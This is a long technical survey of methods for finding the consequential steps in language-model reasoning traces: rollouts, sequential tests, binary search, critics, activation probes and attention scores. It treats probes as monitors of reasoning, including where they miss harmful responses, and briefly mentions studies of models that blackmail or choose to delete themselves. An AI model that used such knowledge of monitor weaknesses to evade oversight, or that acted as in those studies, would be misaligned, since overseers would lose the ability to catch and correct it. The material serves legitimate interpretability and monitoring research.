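Some positions need fewer rollouts than others. If the first 30 rollouts from a position all agree, a researcher can be 95% confident that all other outcomes together occur less than about 10% of the time. More rollouts there will reveal little unless the researcher is looking for a rare outcome. A researcher could draw 30 rollouts at every position and use the remaining rollouts where the outcomes are mixed.

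Stopping as soon as a difference looks significant makes false alarms more likely. A 5% test applied at ten evenly spaced points as the data come in will give a false alarm about 19% of the time. Sequential tests avoid this by setting a stricter stopping rule in advance. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the outcome rate at a position is 40% or 60%. One version of Wald's test is to keep drawing rollouts until one outcome has occurred eight more times than the other. If one of the two rates is correct, the test gives the wrong answer about 4% of the time and takes 37 rollouts on average. A test with a fixed number of rollouts would need about 76 for the same accuracy.

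Sequential tests save compute but take longer, because the researcher has to wait for some results before deciding whether to run more rollouts. Launching 100 rollouts at once and judging by the first 37 to finish would reintroduce a bias, because short rollouts finish first and may end differently from long ones. The researcher has to count rollouts in launch order instead, which means waiting for the slow ones.

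### Binary search

The methods above sample from all or nearly all positions, but binary search skips most of them. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it to find the first error in a wrong solution. They did this to produce training data for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution.

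The search starts at the midpoint of the solution and draws k rollouts. If any of them reaches the right answer, the first half counts as sound and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the error is probably in the first half. The search then repeats this on the remaining half until one step is left.

For a trace of 144 steps, this takes eight rounds, because seven halvings can separate only 128 steps. At 100 rollouts per position, the total is 800 rollouts instead of 14,400. Rollouts from early positions are longer, so the search generates about 100 times as many tokens as the original trace if the turning point is near the end, and about 700 times as many if it is near the beginning. Sampling every position generates 7,200 times as many.

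Luo and colleagues assume that a step is correct if any rollout from it succeeds, which is a strong assumption for models that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a step contains an error from which the model recovers 5% of the time. The chance that at least one rollout succeeds, causing the search to miss the error, rises from 34% with eight rollouts to 99% with 100.

A better rule compares the success rate with a threshold. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) sets the threshold to a fraction of the success rate estimated at the start of the problem, so that a low rate on a hard problem doesn't count as an error. The method also uses the problem's difficulty to guess where the first error is, and starts the search there. In the paper's example, this shortens the search from three rounds to two. Even a good guess can't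 save many rounds, since a full search of 144 steps takes only eight.

Each round can still discard the wrong half by chance, and the search never revisits a discarded half. If each round has a 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in eight rounds is 15%.

### When the probability rises and falls

A more basic problem is that binary search looks for a single change in one direction. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, describes a variant that can find several. It measures the change in success probability across a segment, splits the segment in two if the change exceeds a threshold, and repeats this on each half, down to single tokens. According to the report, this is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the probability moves almost entirely in one direction.

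The search can miss large changes that partly cancel out within a segment. In an invented trace of 144 steps, the model starts with a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. A mistake at step 30 lowers the chance to 20%, a better method at step 40 raises it to 90%, and it reaches 100% by the end. If the search splits any segment where the chance changes by more than 25 points, it splits the whole trace at step 72, because the overall rise is 30 points. The chance rises from 70% to 90% in the first half and from 90% to 100% in the second. Both changes are below the threshold, so the search stops without finding the 50-point fall or the 70-point rise.

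The trace about the number 66666 has a similar dip before sentence 13, so binary search could miss the kind of recovery that makes such a trace interesting.

Checking a coarse grid first reduces the risk. In the invented trace, sampling every 12th step takes 11 positions, and the low value at step 36 would reveal the dip. Sampling all the steps in the two intervals around it takes another 22. The total is 33 positions, less than a quarter of 144, in two rounds instead of eight. This method would still miss a dip that fits between two grid points.

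Some traces have no single turning point. Du and colleagues classified wrong answers by how the probability of the eventual answer changed over the trace. For the thinking model, a single step accounted for at least half of the rise in only 24% of cases, while the rise was more gradual in 59%. For models with thinking mode off, 48% to 56% of cases had such a sudden rise. When the rise is gradual, binary search still returns the step where the probability crosses the threshold, but a slightly different threshold would return a different step.

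### Choosing each position from earlier results

A more flexible search tracks the uncertainty about where the error occurs. *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling* (Merck, 2025), a workshop poster, applied this idea to the ten wrong traces in the data that Bogdan and Macar published. The method assumes that the chance of a correct answer drops once, at an unknown sentence. It assigns a probability to every possible location, draws one rollout where the result should be most informative, updates the probabilities and repeats. An early fluke does less damage than in binary search because later rollouts can outweigh it.

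About 100 rollouts per trace, roughly a hundredth of the number in the original data, were enough to find "reasonable changepoints". In one trace, the model was counting how often the digit 4 appears in a book's page numbers. The method picked out sentence 24, where the model wrongly claimed that the units digits of the remaining pages include no 4 because they run from 1 to 8.

Much of this saving comes from assuming a large drop. Merck assumes a success rate of around 50% before the error and around 5% after it. For a drop of that size, the sample-size formula gives about 12 rollouts per position, so even a plain binary search, which tests eight positions, would need only about 96 in total. Detecting a drop from 55% to 45% would take 388 rollouts per position with either method.

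The evidence for the method is also limited. Merck developed it on the page-number problem, so only nine other traces test it, and acknowledges that some detections were suboptimal. Because the model doesn't allow for the possibility that no error occurred, it will return an error location even for a trace with no error. The model also assumes that recovery is unlikely, which a trace like the one about 66666 would violate.

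Studies of how to find correct answers also have to divide a fixed number of rollouts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Every Rollout Counts*, divided them among partial solutions and gave less weight to solutions that followed the same line of reasoning. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 68.7% accuracy on a set of competition problems using 64 rollouts, while the best competing method reached 67.4% using 256. Allocation can therefore matter a great deal, but the best allocation for interpretability is different. Someone measuring importance should favor the positions with the most uncertain outcomes, rather than the most promising solutions as in a search for correct answers.

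### Replacing rollouts with a cheaper signal

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, used binary search without rollouts to shorten a large model's reasoning traces for training a smaller model. At each midpoint, they prompted the smaller model to judge whether the text so far was enough to solve the problem, searching for the shortest prefix it judged sufficient. Each check takes one judgment instead of a batch of full continuations. The shortened traces improved training, but that doesn't show that the model's judgments match what rollouts would have found.

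Forced answers are another substitute that takes less compute, but they miss plans such as sentence 13 in the 66666 trace, and more sampling doesn't help. Bogdan and Macar collected 100 forced answers at every sentence, the same as the number of rollouts, and calculations came out as the most important kind of sentence. With full rollouts, plans and expressions of doubt ranked higher. Forced answers could still narrow the search for the decisive step. Once the forced answer has changed for good, that step has probably already happened, so an investigator could concentrate full rollouts on the earlier part of the trace.

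A smaller model can also write the rollouts. Researchers who produce training data for process reward models often use a separate "completer" model to continue a partial solution. A completer with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the computation per token, so analyzing a 144-step trace would take about 720 times the computation of the original answer instead of 7,200 times.

Du and colleagues object that the value of a prefix may not carry over from one model to another. Writing down a plan has almost no advantage for a strong model that would have found it anyway, but it may let a weaker model that couldn't have found the plan succeed where it would have failed. A different step might help only the strong model.

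More rollouts can't correct the error introduced by sampling from a smaller model. If the smaller model's success rate typically differs from the original's by 15 percentage points, even unlimited rollouts from it would estimate the original's rate no more accurately than about 11 rollouts from the original. Advantages would be more accurate if the gap stayed constant along the trace, because subtracting one success rate from another would cancel it. A researcher could check whether the gap is constant by sampling from both models at a few positions.

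Substituting a smaller model is riskier for behavior such as blackmail, which depends on a model's dispositions as well as its ability. There is some evidence that models respond differently to reasoning that isn't their own. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into traces that led to blackmail. Sentences from other models' traces had little effect on the outcome, while sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. A smaller model that continues another model's trace starts from an entire prefix it didn't write, so its rollouts may reflect its own behavior more than the behavior under investigation.

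## Predicting importance with judges, critics and probes

Measuring importance with rollouts requires new rollouts for every trace, even when researchers choose carefully where to sample. To avoid this, they could run rollouts on one set of traces, train a model to predict the results, and then use that model to score each later trace in a single pass.

A judge is a language model prompted to rate the importance of steps from their text, with no special training. A critic also works from the text, but researchers have fine-tuned it on rollout results. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the activations of the model that wrote the trace.

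Judges, critics and probes all take far less compute to run than rollouts. A judge that writes 500 tokens of reasoning about each of 144 steps generates 72,000 tokens, about 17 times the length of an average *Thought Anchors* trace. A critic generates no text, and with prefix caching it processes the trace about once. A probe adds almost no compute, because it uses activations the model computes anyway.

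### Testing judges and critics against rollouts

Du and colleagues tested judges and critics on their own rollout data. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and collected ten traces per problem. The main test used traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its thinking mode off. The critics trained on problems from five of the benchmarks, and the sixth, AMC 23, served as a test on unfamiliar material. By the group's changepoint labels, 1.8% of steps were consequential in held-out problems from the first five benchmarks and 2.3% in AMC 23.

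The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The critics started from the same four models, but the group gave each one a numerical output and trained it to predict the value after every step. The difference between two consecutive predictions is the predicted advantage.

Accuracy would be a useless score here, since a predictor that calls every step unimportant is right 98% of the time. Du and colleagues instead ranked the steps by predicted importance and measured the quality of the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps that have appeared so far. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential.

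Even a perfect predictor would have a PR-AUC below 1, because the labels are estimated from 50 rollouts per step and contain errors. To estimate the highest realistic score, the group split the rollouts in half, ranked the steps by the advantages measured in one half, and scored the ranking against labels from the other half. This noise ceiling was a PR-AUC of about 0.6. It is also a rough estimate of the score that a second, smaller round of resampling would achieve.

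The judges predicted importance poorly. When the group asked them for the probability of the final answer before and after each step and took the difference, judges of every size ranked steps no better than chance. Asking directly for the advantage worked better, with PR-AUC on the familiar benchmarks rising from 0.021 for the smallest judge to 0.065 for the best, Qwen3.6-27B. Newer and larger judges did better, so a frontier model might improve on this, but 0.065 is only about a ninth of the ceiling.

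Fine-tuning helped much more, though mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. On those, the critics' PR-AUC was 0.28 to 0.30 on the familiar benchmarks and 0.18 to 0.32 on AMC 23, roughly half the ceiling. It was only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in the right answer.

Someone with time to examine only a few steps cares mostly about the top of the ranking. The next table gives the precision among the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest. Picking steps at random would give a precision of about 2%.

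| Trace ended in | Test problems | Precision of critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Familiar benchmarks | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Wrong answer | AMC 23 | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Right answer | Familiar benchmarks | 8–16% | 72% |
| Right answer | AMC 23 | 18–29% | 56% |

On wrong answers, the critics' most confident picks were about as reliable as a fresh set of rollouts. But if 2% of steps are consequential, a list of the top 0.5% of steps with 60% precision contains only 15% of the consequential ones. When the group extended the list to the top 2%, precision fell to about half the ceiling.

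### Why wrong answers were easier

Du and colleagues suspect that part of the difference between right and wrong answers is an artifact. With its thinking mode off, the model often committed to a wrong answer only at the end, so the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer. A critic can learn to recognize such steps without evaluating the reasoning before them. An obvious mistake may also be easier to spot than the idea that made a solution work.

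The pattern also depends on which outcome the advantage refers to. The results above use self-advantage, the change in the probability of ending at the trace's own answer. When the group used the probability of a correct answer instead, PR-AUC fell to between 0.028 and 0.092 on the familiar benchmarks, against a ceiling of 0.60. Relative to chance, the critics now did at least as well on right answers as on wrong ones, so the turning points of a successful trace are not always hard to identify from its text.

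Results were similar for traces from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but worse for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking mode on. Only about 0.5% of the steps in its thinking traces were consequential, and the critics' PR-AUC was 0.037 to 0.066, with a ceiling of about 0.3. These numbers are probably more relevant to monitoring, because deployed reasoning models write long traces of this kind.

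These results may still be too favorable, because the prompt for both judges and critics included the correct answer and the model's complete response. An investigator could supply both for a finished mathematics trace, but a live monitor would not have the rest of the trace and usually would not know the correct answer.

### Probes for removable steps

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* found that probes could distinguish important from unimportant steps with at least 80% accuracy for five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, reached at most 60% on the same task, even when given the full preceding text.

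However, "important" means different things in the two studies. In the probe study, a step counts as important if the model can no longer answer correctly without it. To find such steps, the researchers kept only correct traces for problems the model usually failed to answer without reasoning. They deleted steps that gave the answer away and cut each trace at the point where the remaining text was enough to produce the answer.

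The group then used gradients to estimate how strongly each step influenced later ones. It labeled steps with little direct or indirect influence on the answer "removable" and tried deleting the others one at a time, starting with the least influential. It kept a deletion if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and still assigned a reasonably high probability to the shortened text. The group labeled the steps that remained "important" and left those deleted during the search unlabeled, because it regarded them as intermediate cases.

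In each attempt, the model had to answer immediately after the shortened trace, so the labels should share the weakness of forced answers. In the trace about the number 66666, the model could answer correctly without the plan in sentence 13 as long as the sentences that carry it out remained, so the search would probably label sentence 13 as removable. A routine calculation could get the opposite label if a later step depends on it, even if its advantage is zero.

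The test was also easier than scoring a whole trace. The group left out steps of intermediate importance and trained and evaluated the probes on equal numbers of important and removable steps, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They split the labeled steps at random into training and test sets, so steps from one trace could end up in both. They also reported each probe's best test accuracy over 30 rounds of training, which slightly favors the probe.

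Part of the gap between the probes and the judge comes from training, since the probes learned from labeled examples and Gemini didn't. To account for this, the group also trained classifiers on the text, including a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a language model that turns text into embeddings. These did better than the judge but worse than the probes. The probes' accuracy on one of the problem sets fell by 10 to 25 percentage points when the group computed a step's activations without the preceding text.

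A step's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so a probe can score the step as soon as the model has written it, an advantage over the critics that Du and colleagues tested. It is less clear whether activations also reveal which steps are consequential, because neither study trained a probe on advantage labels. The smallest critic started from Qwen3-1.7B, the model that wrote the traces, so it had access to much the same internal representations as a probe would. It did no better than critics built on other models, which is a discouraging hint for probes.

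### What 80% accuracy means when few steps matter

Suppose a probe for consequential steps did reach 80% accuracy on balanced classes, with the errors evenly divided. It would flag 80% of consequential steps (its sensitivity) and correctly pass over 80% of the rest (its specificity). Suppose it is then applied to 10,000 steps, of which 2% are consequential.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
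| Consequential steps | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Other steps | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| All steps | 2,120 | 7,880 | 10,000 |

The probe flags 21% of all steps, and only 160 of its 2,120 flags are correct, a precision of 7.5%. In a 144-step trace, it would flag about 30 steps, of which two or three would matter. In thinking traces, where 0.5% of steps are consequential, precision would fall to 2%. If 2% of steps are consequential, the probe would need a specificity of 98.4%, with the same sensitivity, for half of its flags to be correct.

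The calculation doesn't apply to removability itself. In most of the tests, about a quarter of the steps in the shortened traces survived the search, and at that share the same probe would have a precision of 57%. The problem comes from applying an accuracy measured on balanced data to rare events.

A predictor with many false alarms can still be useful as a filter if rollouts then check the steps it flags. Each flagged step needs one batch of rollouts before it and one after. If the flags fall at random, about 38% of positions need sampling, which reduces the compute multiple for a 144-step trace from 7,200 to about 2,700. The rollouts would eliminate most of the false alarms but couldn't recover the one in five consequential steps that the probe missed.

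Limiting the checks to a fixed budget saves more tokens. The top 2% of a 144-step trace is about three steps, so checking them takes at most six batches of 100 rollouts, or about 300 times the tokens of the trace. The critics' rankings may be good enough to make this worthwhile for an investigator working on a wrong answer, but if the answer is right, most of those rollouts would probably go to steps that made no difference.

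### Following a probe along the trace

A probe can predict how the trace will end instead of classifying steps. A researcher can update this prediction as the model writes to estimate, with little compute, the value curve that rollouts measure. A sudden jump in the estimate would suggest a consequential step.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The probes had to predict which of four answers the model would eventually choose, using activations from the start of its trace up to a random point. A probe that used a single token's activations performed near chance, but an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, worked well.

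On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from the start of a trace. In 215 of 522 traces, its confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the probe's accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. The probe was also well calibrated, so predictions it made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time.

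Boppana and colleagues used the probe's confidence to stop the model early, which they describe as infeasible with resampling. On the general-knowledge questions, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence saved half of the tokens with the same loss in performance. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30% respectively, presumably at other thresholds.

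The same signal could help investigators choose which traces to run rollouts on. If a probe's confidence is high from the first step and stays high, the trace probably has no consequential steps, and an investigator can skip it. On easy questions, this could rule out a large share of traces with almost no compute.

Locating individual steps is harder. Boppana and colleagues checked whether jumps of 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence coincided with the model reconsidering or backtracking. For DeepSeek-R1 on general-knowledge questions, reconsiderations were twice as common soon after a jump. The pattern didn't hold on the science questions, and for GPT-OSS the reconsideration tended to come before the jump. The results also depended heavily on how many steps apart the two events could be and still count as coinciding.

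In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict, from the prompt and the reasoning, whether a model's final response would be harmful. They tested the probes on seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

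Here too, probes on a single token did badly. The predicted probability moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, which would hide the 0.1 shift that defines a consequential step. The group steadied the signal by keeping the highest value each of the probe's internal features had reached so far in the trace. This raised the average AUC from 0.72 to 0.925. Three language models acting as judges scored between 0.66 and 0.88 on the same data.

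The group then treated the predictions along a trace as a trajectory and described its shape with measures such as the average level, trend and volatility. A second classifier used these measures to make the final prediction. The trajectory helped most where the ordinary probe did badly and added little where it was already strong. In the 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data where the ordinary probe had an AUC below 0.7, the trajectory added 0.217 to the AUC on average.

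A monitor that relies on the text of the reasoning would misjudge cases where harmless-looking reasoning precedes a harmful response, or the reverse. The group found such mismatches in 3% to 12% of cases. At a 5% false alarm rate, the ordinary probe and the trajectory classifier each caught about 40% of them. The trajectory classifier did slightly better in most comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

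For mathematics, the trajectories could predict errors almost as well from the first 5% of a trace as from all of it. This makes them useful for early warning, but it also suggests that the probe mostly measured how hard the problem was for the model. Because the rest of the trace barely improved the prediction, the probe is little help in finding which later step went wrong.

Neither study reports comparing jumps in the probe's curve with advantages measured by rollouts. Pooling over earlier tokens could also blur the timing of the jumps. For example, an average over all tokens so far reacts more slowly to new tokens as the trace grows.

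Bigelow and colleagues, who branched at every token in *Forking Paths*, suggested using activations in a more targeted way, to predict where an answer is about to fork. The predictor would only have to choose the tokens worth sampling, and rollouts would measure the size and direction of the effect.

### Tests with resampled labels

Most of the probes described so far were trained and tested on labels from a single outcome per trace, which may not be the outcome the model usually produces. In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks to avoid this problem, mostly by taking the test labels from resampling. They compared probes with GPT-5.2 as a judge and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and tested each method on familiar and unfamiliar material.

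Their main score multiplies the share of positive cases that a method identifies by the share of negative cases that it identifies. Guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the 80% probe in the earlier example would score 0.64. The table covers eight of the nine tasks, leaving out the one about choosing which sentences to keep in a shortened trace.

| What the method had to predict | Result on unfamiliar material |
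|---|---|
| Whether the model is about to stop reasoning | All probes had an AUC above 0.90; the judge scored below chance |
| Whether the model will issue a command to delete itself | Two types of probe scored highest, though AUC was similar for the judge |
| Whether a trace will raise or lower the confidence that the model later reports | All methods near chance |
| Whether a user's stated opinion swayed the answer | Probes and the judge near chance |
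| Whether a professor's hint swayed the answer | Best probe 0.67; judge without examples 0.46 |
| Whether the answer is one that the model rarely gives | Most methods near chance |
| Whether the trace is unusually long for its question | The judge did best; one type of probe came close |
| How undecided the model is partway through | All methods did worse than always predicting the average |

Probes had their clearest advantage in predicting when Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning. The group resampled 50 continuations from each candidate point and counted the point as positive if at least 45 stopped between 20 and 60 tokens later, and as negative if at least 45 ran for more than 200 tokens. All the points came just before the model stated an answer, so the text often looked as if it was about to end. On unfamiliar material, GPT-5.2 predicted a stop in 93% to 100% of cases, although only half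 the cases were positive.

In the self-deletion task, a user repeatedly told Google's Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong, and the model could type a command to shut itself down if it became frustrated. Of the nine tasks, this is the closest to a monitor that predicts an agent's next action. The probes did well. The judge had a similar AUC, so it ranked the conversations about as well as the probes did, but it lost points because its threshold was badly set.

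Results were weak on tasks that required predicting how a trace compares with others from the same prompt. For example, Qwen3-32B advised reporting a younger sibling for shoplifting in 77% of runs, and the task was to tell from one run whether its answer was the common or the rare one. On unfamiliar questions, most methods barely beat chance. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that a single trace may not contain this information. If so, no predictor could replace rollouts for this purpose, however much training data it had.

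The successes also have limits. The stopping task had only 58 test cases and the self-deletion task 100, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Both left out cases where the resampled outcomes were mixed. This makes the labels reliable, but it leaves out the middle of the probability range, and a consequential step, which by definition changes the probability, often moves it to or from there. None of the tasks directly tests which step changed the outcome.

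### New tasks and updated models

A predictor for deployed agents would have to work on tasks that its training data didn't cover, which is sometimes possible. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* were trained on general-knowledge questions and transferred to science questions without further training. Fine-tuning them on 20 science questions made little difference. But both sets of questions used the same four-option format, so the probes always had the same kind of answer to predict.

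Other transfers failed, even within mathematics. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that AUC on grade-school problems was 0.187 lower when they trained the trajectory classifier on MATH, a set of competition problems, than when they trained it on grade-school problems. The loss in the opposite direction was only 0.033. Ivanova and colleagues found that a probe explained 42% of the variation in how undecided a model was on familiar questions, but did worse than a constant guess on new sets of questions. They suspect that the probe still detected something about confidence but converted it to the wrong scale.

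If the scale is the problem, adjusting it may take much less data than training a new probe. Chrabąszcz and colleagues kept a harmfulness probe fixed and retrained only the trajectory classifier on Aegis, another safety dataset. AUC rose from 0.734 to 0.846 for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.307 to 0.933 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Gemma 4's initial AUC was well below chance, so reversing the probe's ranking would have raised it to 0.693, which may account for part of the improvement. A monitor can also avoid resetting a threshold by inspecting a fixed share of traces, those with the highest scores, as long as the ranking transfers.

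None of these studies tested whether probes and critics still work after the monitored model is updated. A probe depends on the model's internal representations, which further training can shift. An old probe can't be used at all on a new model whose layers differ in number or size. A critic can process text from any model, but its predictions may be out of date because the same step can have a different advantage in a stronger model.

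The removability study suggests a partial solution. The group fed one model's traces through a second model and trained probes on the second model's activations. These probes predicted the first model's labels about as accurately as probes on the first model's own activations. A developer could therefore keep one fixed model for reading traces, so that an update to the monitored model wouldn't change the probe's inputs. But the second model would have to process every trace, and the labels could still go out of date. The group also trained a new probe for each pair of models, so the study doesn't show that an existing probe would keep working after the monitored model changes.

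### What the labels cost

Du and colleagues collected 1,800 traces per model. If those traces had been as long as the ones in *Thought Anchors*, drawing 50 rollouts per step would have taken 27 billion tokens, as many as writing about 6.5 million traces. At $2 per million tokens, that is about $55,000. Spread over 10 million monitored traces, it adds about two thirds of a trace's tokens to each, a tiny fraction of the tokens needed to resample it. A developer that updates its models every few weeks might have to pay the $55,000 many times.

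One of several ways to reduce the compute needed is to train probes on labels that don't require resampling. For the stopping task, Ivanova and colleagues used resampling only for the 58 test cases and about 100 more for tuning. Their two training sets had 46,160 examples each, labeled by how far each point was from the end of its trace. The probes trained on these rough labels still did very well when tested against labels from resampling.

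Existing data can also replace traces for training probes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues inserted examples from published safety datasets into a template that asked the model whether they were harmful, and trained probes on the resulting activations. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this gave an AUC of 0.959, compared with 0.972 for probes trained on the model's own responses. This method works because people have already labeled large collections of text as harmful or harmless. Using it to find consequential steps would require a collection of steps with labels that fit the model in question.

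Predictors of value can be trained without extra sampling, because every finished trace is a rollout from each of its own prefixes. If 70% of the traces with similar prefixes end in a correct answer, a predictor trained on whether each trace succeeded or failed minimizes its average error by predicting 0.7. Given enough traces, it can therefore learn probabilities from individual results. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* learned to predict answers this way.

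The method can't produce self-advantage directly, because every trace matches its own final answer and all the labels would be 1. The predictor has to learn the probability of each possible answer or action instead. It also needs many more traces, since all the prefixes of one trace share a single result. A predictor that is good at estimating value may still be poor at estimating advantage, because small errors in two neighboring predictions can easily exceed the true difference between the values. Checking for this takes rollouts, but a few hundred well-chosen positions would be enough, using a small fraction of the compute needed to label whole traces.

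## Attention and gradient scores as cheaper substitutes

Critics and most probes must be trained on labeled traces before they can score a new one. Another group of methods, which needs no labels or rollouts, runs a finished trace back through the model that generated it and estimates how much each part contributed to what came later. Most of these methods require the model's weights, which customers of closed models don't have.

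### Receiver heads

A language model draws on earlier text through attention. For each token it processes, every attention head assigns weights that add up to 1 across the tokens so far, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The 14-billion-parameter model in *Thought Anchors* has 1,920 heads.

Bogdan and Macar suspected that important sentences receive extra attention from later ones. For each head, they averaged the weights between tokens to get one weight for each pair of sentences. They then averaged the weight each sentence received from later sentences, leaving out its nearest neighbors. Some heads concentrate on a handful of sentences. To find these heads, they computed the kurtosis of each head's averages, which is high when a few extreme values dominate. They call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads, and they score a sentence by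 the average attention it gets from them.

The same heads tend to stand out on different problems. Each head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half. Plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks scored highest, and calculations scored low. Plans and expressions of doubt also score high when measured with rollouts, but self-checks score low.

Evidence that receiver heads have a special role in reasoning is weak. Disabling the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling 512 mostly different heads, with the same number in each layer, cut it to 37%. But 512 is more than a quarter of all heads, and the scores come from only the top 16 to 64. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference to accuracy.

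A sentence's position also affects its score. Later sentences compete with more text for attention, which lowers their scores, but they are closer to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and Macar found no sign that this invalidated their results, but corrected for it only by leaving out near neighbors.

The scores take almost no extra compute because the model calculates attention weights anyway, but fast inference software often discards them. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models combine evidence, had to run the trace through the model one extra time when its software didn't return the weights. Storing every weight for a 4,208-token trace would take about 68 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it makes sense to average the weights by sentence, one layer at a time.

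### Attention suppression

High attention to a sentence doesn't prove that it had any effect. To test whether it did, Bogdan and Macar blocked attention to the sentence in every head and layer and ran the same trace through the model. At each later token, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. They then averaged the logarithms of these divergences over each later sentence to get the blocked sentence's direct effect on it.

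Testing the effect of blocking a sentence takes one pass over the text that follows it. Doing this for every sentence in a 144-sentence trace means reading about 72 times the length of the trace, while running 100 rollouts per sentence means generating about 7,200 times its length. Reading a token is also faster than generating one.

In the trace about the number 66666, suppression linked sentence 12, where the model decided to check its answer of 20 bits, to sentence 43, where it noted that the new method gave 19. It also linked sentence 32, which gives the decimal value, to the later sentences where the model rechecked that value. Such links would be hard to isolate with rollouts, which measure a sentence's total effect, including its effect through the text the model writes in between.

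The model never processes text with a blocked sentence in normal use, so the blocking itself may cause some of the measured shift. Bogdan and Macar therefore checked both kinds of attention score against rollouts.

### What a correlation of 0.2 permits

For this check, they used rollouts to measure how one sentence affected a later one. They compared how often the later sentence, or a close paraphrase, appeared in rollouts that kept the earlier sentence and in rollouts that replaced it with something different in meaning.

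Receiver-head scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with these effects on later sentences, and the correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces. For attention suppression, the average was 0.20 overall and the correlation was positive in 19 traces. The average rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five positions apart, which have fewer sentences between them to carry indirect effects. These correlations don't show how well either score predicts a change in the final answer.

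A correlation of 0.22 is enough to show that two measures are related across many sentences, but one measure predicts little about the other for any single sentence. If both measures follow a bell curve, the top tenth of sentences by receiver-head score would contain about 18% of the top tenth by measured effect, compared with 10% for a random choice. Running rollouts on only the higher-scoring half of the sentences would keep about 66% of the most influential ones, compared with 50% for a random half. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which is about protecting reasoning models from distillation, treats high-scoring sentences as thought anchors without running rollouts, but the correlation is too weak to justify that for individual sentences.

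Noise in the rollouts makes the agreement look worse than it is. Suppose a later sentence appears in about half of the rollouts, and we compare 100 rollouts that contain the earlier sentence with 50 usable ones that don't. The difference in how often the later sentence appears then has a standard error of about 0.09. In a trace about page numbers, the effects that Bogdan and Macar highlight range from 0.06 to 0.43, so the smallest is smaller than this standard error.

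The standard correction for noise is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the rollouts)

Reliability here means the correlation between two independent rounds of rollouts. If reliability were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.22 would imply a true correlation of about 0.31, and if it were 0.25, about 0.44. Noise alone could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.22 only if reliability were about 0.05, which would make the rollouts nearly worthless. Most of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the methods measuring different things.

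### Tracing a response back to the prompt

Attention scores can also be chained. If sentence 40 depends on sentence 20, and sentence 20 depends on a line in the prompt, multiplying the weights along the path gives that line some credit for sentence 40. The web page *Thought Anchors vs Attention Anchors* does this with plain attention weights averaged over all heads and layers, and shows the results beside rollout scores. But attention weights don't measure what each token contributes once a head attends to it.

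Gradients take more of the computation into account. A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when an input changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every input. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* used gradients to choose which steps to try deleting. Integrated gradients, a well-known refinement, averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one. According to *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), integrated gradients can take more than ten hours to explain a 5,000-token response because the method has to explain each token separately.

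FlashTrace explains a whole span of text at once. In each layer, it adds up the internal vectors of all tokens in the span. It then estimates how much smaller that total would be without each earlier token's contribution. A token contributes the same vector to every later token, scaled by the attention weight, so FlashTrace can add up the weights first and process the vector only once.

When FlashTrace explains an answer this way, most of the credit goes to the reasoning just before it. To carry credit back to the prompt, the method therefore makes a second pass, or hop, that explains the reasoning itself, with each reasoning token weighted by the credit it received in the first pass.

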